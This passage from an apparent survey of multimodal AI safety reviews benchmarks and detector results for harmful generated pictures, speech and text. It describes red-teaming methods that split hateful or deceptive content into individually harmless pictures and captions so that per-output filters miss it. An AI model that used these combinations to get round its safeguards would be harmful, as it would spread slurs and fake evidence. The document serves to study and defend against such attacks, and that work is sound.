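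Outside detectors also did badly. Zhu and colleagues tested five of them on 500 pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless pictures of the same types. The detectors found between 1.6 and 44 percent of the harmful pictures when given only the picture. One of them, Llama Guard 4, improved from 14.6 to 43 percent when it also received the user's request, so some of the evidence of harm was in the text of the request.

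GPT-5.4 found 62.6 percent of the harmful pictures when given a general safety policy. It found 90.8 percent when the researchers made it check, for each of the five functions, whether the relevant content was there, whether it was harmful and whether the picture supported the harm. It flagged no harmless pictures either way. The researchers built the method and the benchmark around the same five functions, so the method may do less well on other pictures.

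### Are instructions a text problem?

A generator that can draw readable labels, arrows and tables can put harmful instructions into a picture, with a layout that makes them easier to follow. FVH-Bench weakens the common assumption that text does harm through instructions and pictures through shock. BAGEL seemed to fit that assumption in Uni-SafeBench, where its text on illegal activities was much less safe than its pictures.

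Zhu and colleagues also compared pictures with text. They wrote plain-text versions of 100 requests, leaving out the instructions about colour, layout and style. In sessions a week apart, five trained raters scored how well the text and the generated picture each supported the harmful purpose. The pictures scored higher for all five functions, with the largest advantage for false evidence and simulated interfaces.

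This comparison probably favours the pictures. The texts are stripped-down versions of the requests, so they are less persuasive, and explain procedures less well, than what a chatbot could have written. The researchers also didn't check that the text and the picture contained the same information. The raters judged how useful the material looked, which may differ from whether a dangerous procedure would work.

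Some of the high harm scores have a similar weakness. If a request asked for a placeholder where a dangerous detail would go, a picture with the placeholder could still get the highest harm score, though its usability score might be lower. Nobody tested whether the procedures were correct.

Zhu and colleagues also report that generators that followed requests more closely produced more harmful pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across the 11 models. This is expected because every request asked for something harmful, so a picture that followed it closely was bound to score high for harm.

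The study shows that a developer can't rely on the text policy alone to cover dangerous instructions, though it doesn't show that pictures are better than text for teaching someone to do harm. The result for false records and screenshots also fits Walton's and Rini's arguments, because a convincing screenshot of a bank transfer looks like proof in a way that a written claim about the transfer doesn't.

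### What the law already distinguishes

Laws treated media differently long before AI. In English law, defamation in a lasting form, such as print, is libel, and a person can usually sue for it without proving a financial loss. Defamation in passing speech is slander, which normally requires that proof. The law was more lenient towards speech partly because spoken words used to disappear. A recording of a synthetic voice lasts, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

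Newer laws are mostly stricter with pictures and sound than with text. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so text can't be a deepfake. Article 50 requires anyone who makes a deepfake in a professional capacity to disclose that it is artificial. AI-written text needs this disclosure only if it is published to inform the public about matters of public interest, and it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

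The EU has since gone further by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A written sexual story about a named adult isn't imagery, though it may still break harassment or defamation laws.

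United States law also treats pictures and voices differently. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers only visual depictions, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent.

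The medium matters much less in laws about instructions. A US statute on explosives makes it a crime to distribute information on making a bomb "by any means", if the person intends it to help with a violent federal crime. The statute therefore covers diagrams and recordings as well as typed pages.

These laws don't settle what a developer should do. Some harmful content is legal, and most of the laws apply to people who publish or distribute something, while a model produces its output before anyone knows what the user will do with it. But legislators have been strict about pictures and voices mainly where the harm comes from realism or intimacy. Where it comes from information, they haven't limited the law to a particular medium. A safety policy could reasonably make the same distinction.

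### A battlefield scene

Suppose a novelist is writing about a soldier who steps on a mine and dies slowly, calling for his brother. She wants a model to draft the scene, illustrate it and narrate it for the audiobook.

A developer that only wants the same verdict for text, images and audio can simply decline all three requests or accept all three. If it declines them, the model can't write a scene that would be ordinary in a war novel. If it accepts them, the model will make a photorealistic picture of a dead soldier that someone could post as news from a real war.

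A developer that applies the same norm to text, images and audio could start by allowing fiction to be as violent as the story needs, while barring the model from explaining how to hurt anyone or making anything that could pass as a record of real people or events. The table shows how that might work.

| What the novelist asks for | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The death scene in prose | Write it in full | Readers know that it is fiction |
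| A charcoal drawing of the scene | Draw it, with the wound | Nobody would take it for a record |
| A photorealistic picture with uniforms from a current war | Decline and offer the drawing | It could pass as evidence |
| A narration in a preset voice, including the soldier's cries | Speak it | It is clearly a performance |
| The soldier's last words in a living general's voice | Decline and offer another voice | It would put words in a real person's mouth |
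| Working plans for the mine, in any form | Decline | The plans do the same harm in words, in a diagram or aloud |

OpenAI's and Google's written rules would probably allow the first two requests and the narration in a preset voice, because both make exceptions for creative or artistic work. Whether their products would draw the wound depends more on their image filters than on those rules.

A defender of the same-verdict policy could object that the photorealistic picture isn't a fair match for the prose, because it adds realistic uniforms and the look of a news photograph. If only the charcoal drawing counts as a match, the model gives the drawing and the prose the same verdict, and the two policies agree in this case. The policies then differ mainly over which requests to treat as equivalent, and settling that requires asking what each output could do that the others can't.

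The same-norm policy also has a weakness, because a developer can justify almost any difference between outputs on principle after the fact. The novelist could test the developer's explanation by requesting the same photorealistic scene with invented uniforms, in a war on another planet. If the concern was fake evidence, the model should draw it, blood included. If it still declines, the rule was probably about blood in pictures, and the developer would need a different reason for allowing the same blood in the prose.

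## When are text and generated media harmful only together?

Text and a picture that are harmless separately can be harmful together when one supplies what the other lacks, such as a target, apparent proof or a detail. A filter that checks each output separately can't detect this, and even strong models that check both together often miss it. It is still unclear how often a single model produces such combinations, because the benchmark built to measure this scores only the whole response.

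A user might ask for a photo of a family picnic and a caption about uninvited pests. Each is harmless alone, since the photo is ordinary and the caption could be about wasps. If the family visibly belongs to an ethnic minority, the two together are a slur.

A realistic picture of a flooded underground station is a harmless illustration, and a short report of a flood that never happened could be the opening of a novel. Together, they look like a news story with photographic evidence.

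Ordinary instructions can also be unusable without a diagram. "Take off the cover and join the two marked points" could refer to almost any appliance, and a wiring diagram of an electricity meter could come from a textbook. Together, they might show someone how to steal electricity.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark from Apple, labels such cases with three letters for the verdicts on the picture, the text and the combination. S means safe, B borderline and U unsafe. All three examples are S-S-U.

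A model can produce harmful combinations of text and images and still look perfectly consistent when each output is judged separately. If it complies in both text and images and every output passes, the safety gap and the disagreement rate are both zero. Comparing the verdict on the text with the verdict on the picture can't distinguish S-S-S (safe text, safe picture, safe together) from S-S-U (safe text, safe picture, unsafe together). Applying the same norm to each output doesn't help either, unless the norm also covers the whole response. Under a rule against fake evidence, for example, a generated picture of a flood passes because it makes no claim, and the report it accompanies passes because it offers no evidence.

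In combined harm, each output is harmless on its own, which isn't true when a model merges harmless input pictures into one unsafe picture. Unlike contextual safety, combined harm also doesn't depend on the user's request, so someone who sees only the finished response can recognise the slur.

### A benchmark for text and pictures together

In Lee and colleagues' notation, a written request answered with both text and an image is (0, 1, 1, 1). None of UniSAFE's seven tasks has this form, because each calls for only text or only an image as output. Luo, Guo and colleagues tested this form with 495 written requests in *UnifiedAttack* (October 2026).

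They look for "synergistic" harm, in which coordinated text and images are much more harmful than either would be alone. In places they use a stricter definition, harm greater than the sum of the parts. Neither definition requires the parts to be harmless. If written instructions are already dangerous and a picture makes them easier to follow, the response counts, even though the text would have been judged unsafe on its own.

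Luo and colleagues took 403 requests from MM-SafetyBench, an older test for models that read images, and wrote 92 new ones about disinformation, such as requests for forged documents to support a false story. A language model screened the requests and kept those that met three conditions:

- the harmful task needs a picture, and text alone would not be enough
- the picture makes the harm more effective, for example by clarifying a procedure or providing false proof
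- current image generators can draw it

The last condition excludes complicated flowcharts and pictures with many labels, although the newer generators in FVH-Bench produced detailed diagrams and records. The exclusion may have made sense for older generators, but it now leaves out some of the pictures most likely to turn ordinary steps into usable instructions.

GPT-4o-mini scored the text and picture together, giving refusals 0 and other responses up to 10, depending on the potential harm, how usable the response was and whether the picture added to the text. Responses that scored at least 4 counted as unsafe. The table shows the unsafe-output rates in the baseline condition, where the requests apparently made no attempt to get around the safeguards. The "All" column also includes sexual content and political lobbying.

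| Model | All | Disinformation | Physical harm | Privacy | Illegal activity | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 47.8% | 30.9% | 29.0% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 40.2% | 30.9% | 21.7% | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.2% | 40.2% | 26.8% | 27.5% | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.5% | 60.9% | 34.0% | 56.5% | 35.9% | 5.5% |
| BAGEL | 44.0% | 59.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 39.1% | 11.0% |

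Disinformation was the worst or second-worst of the seven categories for every model. This fits the argument that pictures are especially harmful when people take them as evidence. The low rates for hate speech may mean that the models handle hateful requests better, or that the judge, like many detectors, misses hate that arises only from the combination of text and image.

These rates show how often the whole response was harmful, but not how often it was harmful *only* as a whole. The screening applied to the requests, and Luo and colleagues don't report separate scores for the text and the picture. In many of the unsafe responses, the text alone might have failed. A researcher could find out from the existing outputs by judging the text, the picture and the combination separately:

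- combined-harm rate = (responses in which the text passes, the picture passes and the whole fails) / *N*

Some of the results also don't concern a single model. Luo and colleagues describe each system as a language model that specifies a picture and a decoder that draws it. GPT-4.1 can't generate images, so any pictures in its responses must have come from another model. All five models are fairly old.

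### Harmless pictures that form a harmful set

In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (July 2026), Lv, Cui and colleagues require each part to be harmless, but they study sets of pictures without any text. They used language models to write harmful scenarios, split each scenario into several visual clues and had image generators draw each clue as a separate, harmless picture. They took other sets from existing collections.

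Lv and colleagues tested detectors on 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets of pictures. Commercial moderation services usually check one picture at a time, so the researchers placed the pictures in each set side by side in a single image. They also gave the general-purpose models the same pictures as separate images in one request.

| Detector | Harmful sets caught, side by side | Harmless sets flagged, side by side | Harmful sets caught, separate pictures | Harmless sets flagged, separate pictures |
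|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 10% | 76% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 9% | 94% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 10% | 86% | 19% |

All three general-purpose models caught more harmful sets when they received the pictures separately. GPT-5.4 also raised fewer false alarms, while Claude and Gemini raised more. Some of the harmless sets were confusing. In one, GPT-5.4 mistook collectors trading tickets for an illegal deal.

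The results may overstate the performance of these three models, because Lv and colleagues also used them to label the sets and accepted an automatic label when all three agreed. Human annotators also reviewed the sets, which should reduce this bias. Lv and colleagues also trained a small detector, MiShield-8B, to identify important objects in each picture and explain how they are connected. It detected 92 percent of the harmful sets and flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones, but its training data came from the same collection as the test data.

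We can't tell from this study how well the detectors would handle a picture with a caption. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer, because some of its pictures contain signs or speech bubbles. The researchers asked five commercial image generators to draw short stories, one picture at a time. Each picture was meant to look ordinary, while the whole story conveyed hatred of a group. They used 55 stories, each in two languages and three visual styles, and ran every version three times.

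Between 2 and 6 percent of the sessions failed to produce a complete story, for safety or technical reasons. Human annotators judged 80 to 99 percent of the completed stories hateful. The two lowest rates came from Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, which often garbled Chinese writing. Annotators judged 64 and 66 percent of their Chinese stories hateful, compared with 97 and 99 percent of their English ones. So in some stories, the harm depended on legible words as well as on what the pictures showed.

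In one published story, the last picture and its caption arguably convey the stereotype by themselves, so not every example is harmful only in combination. Even so, OpenAI's moderation service detected only 7 percent of the hateful stories when given the pictures joined into one image. Llama Guard 4, which received the pictures separately, detected 1 percent.

### Why separate filters fail

The difference between separate and joint checks is easiest to see as two rules. If *a*, *b* and *c* are thresholds for harm scores:

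- separate checks: block if the text score ≥ *a* or the picture score ≥ *b*
- joint check: block if the score for the whole response ≥ *c*

In the picnic example, the text and the picture both score low. A developer could catch the combination by lowering a threshold, but the product would then also block ordinary family photos or captions about wasps.

Some filters also cannot check a whole response. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an open image filter from Google that checks one picture at a time against a written policy. The filter's stated scope excludes pictures whose harm comes from combining the scene with words printed on it, and conversations that mix text and pictures.

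A safety filter needs access to both the text and the media to catch this kind of harm, but that is often not enough. *SingGuard* (2026) compares safety filters on several kinds of images, and every filter did worst on hateful memes. None scored above 0.87 on them in F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful. A perfect filter would score 1.

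Palaskar and colleagues measured the difficulty more directly, using 8,187 pairs of a real photograph and a written request. Human annotators labelled the safety of each photograph, request and pair. When all three were unsafe, models classified about 90 percent of the pairs correctly. When only the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20 and 55 percent.

In 34 percent of the errors on the combined label, the model had classified both the picture and the text correctly. It had evidently understood each part well enough but failed to combine them. Telling models to assess the picture, the text and then the combination raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.46 to 0.54 but hardly changed the results of stronger models. The pairs represent what a user might send to a model rather than its responses, but a filter that checks a finished answer has much the same task.

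Palaskar and colleagues also found that models often made the opposite error, rating a combination as unsafe because one part was, even when the other part made it educational. For example, an image filter might reject a picture of an open fracture that appears beside a first-aid instructor's treatment steps. A good joint check could allow the picture because of the steps, which a separate image check can't take into account.

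*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) suggests a good way to test for both errors, using groups of four made by pairing each of two pictures with each of two requests. The same design would work for outputs. A researcher could pair the family photo and a photo of wasps with each of two captions, the one about pests and one about lunch. Only the family photo with the pest caption is a slur, so a detector that reacts only to the word "pests" or only to the family will get at least one of the four combinations wrong.

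### The cost of a joint check

A joint check can't finish until both parts exist. If the text takes 5 seconds, the picture 20 and the check 2, a product that holds back everything until the check finishes makes the user wait 22 seconds for text that could have started appearing almost at once.

A fairly simple way to avoid most of this wait is to show the text immediately and hold back only the picture until the joint check has finished. This works because each part is harmless alone. ChatGPT already checks finished pictures before users see them, so that check would need to receive the text as well. It would also have to cover the earlier conversation, because the user could ask for the picture again later.

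A more careful check also takes more computation. The five-function check that Zhu and colleagues developed for FVH-Bench needed an average of 1.57 model calls per picture instead of one. The added time depends on the model and on how many calls can run in parallel.

When a story develops over several turns, a product can act before the harmful combination is complete. Leng and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read all the user's prompts so far before each new picture. The model stopped 97 percent of the hateful stories and 2 percent of the harmless ones. When it checked the finished pictures instead, it caught only about two-thirds of the hateful stories.

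Prompts probably make the task easier because they describe in words what the pictures only suggest. The harmless stories also differed from the hateful ones in small ways, such as a friendly remark in place of a hostile one, so a single hostile line may have been enough to identify many hateful stories. Reading prompts would work less well if the user asked only for "an article with a suitable picture" and the model chose the harmful combination itself.

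False alarms may be the biggest drawback of a joint check. If one response in 1,000 is harmful only as a whole, and the check performs as well as GPT-5.4 did on separate pictures, then in 100,000 responses it would catch about 76 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 6,300 harmless ones. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because Lv and colleagues included the harmless sets to see whether detectors read too much into them, but most alarms would still be false.

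Making a model less cautious about borderline requests can also make it refuse fewer unsafe ones. When Palaskar and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 different instructions, its refusal rate fell from 62 to 10 percent for borderline requests, but also from 91 to 54 percent for unsafe requests.

Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by using a milder response than blocking. A visible "AI-generated" label inside the flood report's picture would remove most of the picture's value as proof, and an author who wanted an illustration would lose little. A label would not make the picnic caption less of a slur, so the product would have to change the caption or withhold either the caption or the picture.

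### Text with speech

None of the benchmarks above tests text together with speech. The closest evidence comes from *AudioGuard*, where some recordings combine a public figure's voice with a false claim, but the words and the voice are part of the same audio.

A voice assistant that also shows text could produce a similar harm across two outputs. It might use a preset voice to announce that a school is closed, while an on-screen caption names the real head teacher as the speaker. The voice imitates nobody and the name is harmless by itself, but together they attribute a statement to someone who never made it.

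A joint check would be harder to fit into a live conversation, because people notice a pause of a few seconds much more in speech than before a picture appears. The assistant could instead start speaking and hold back the caption. The check would also need the audio itself, since the caption "Well done" means something different if the voice is laughing at the user.
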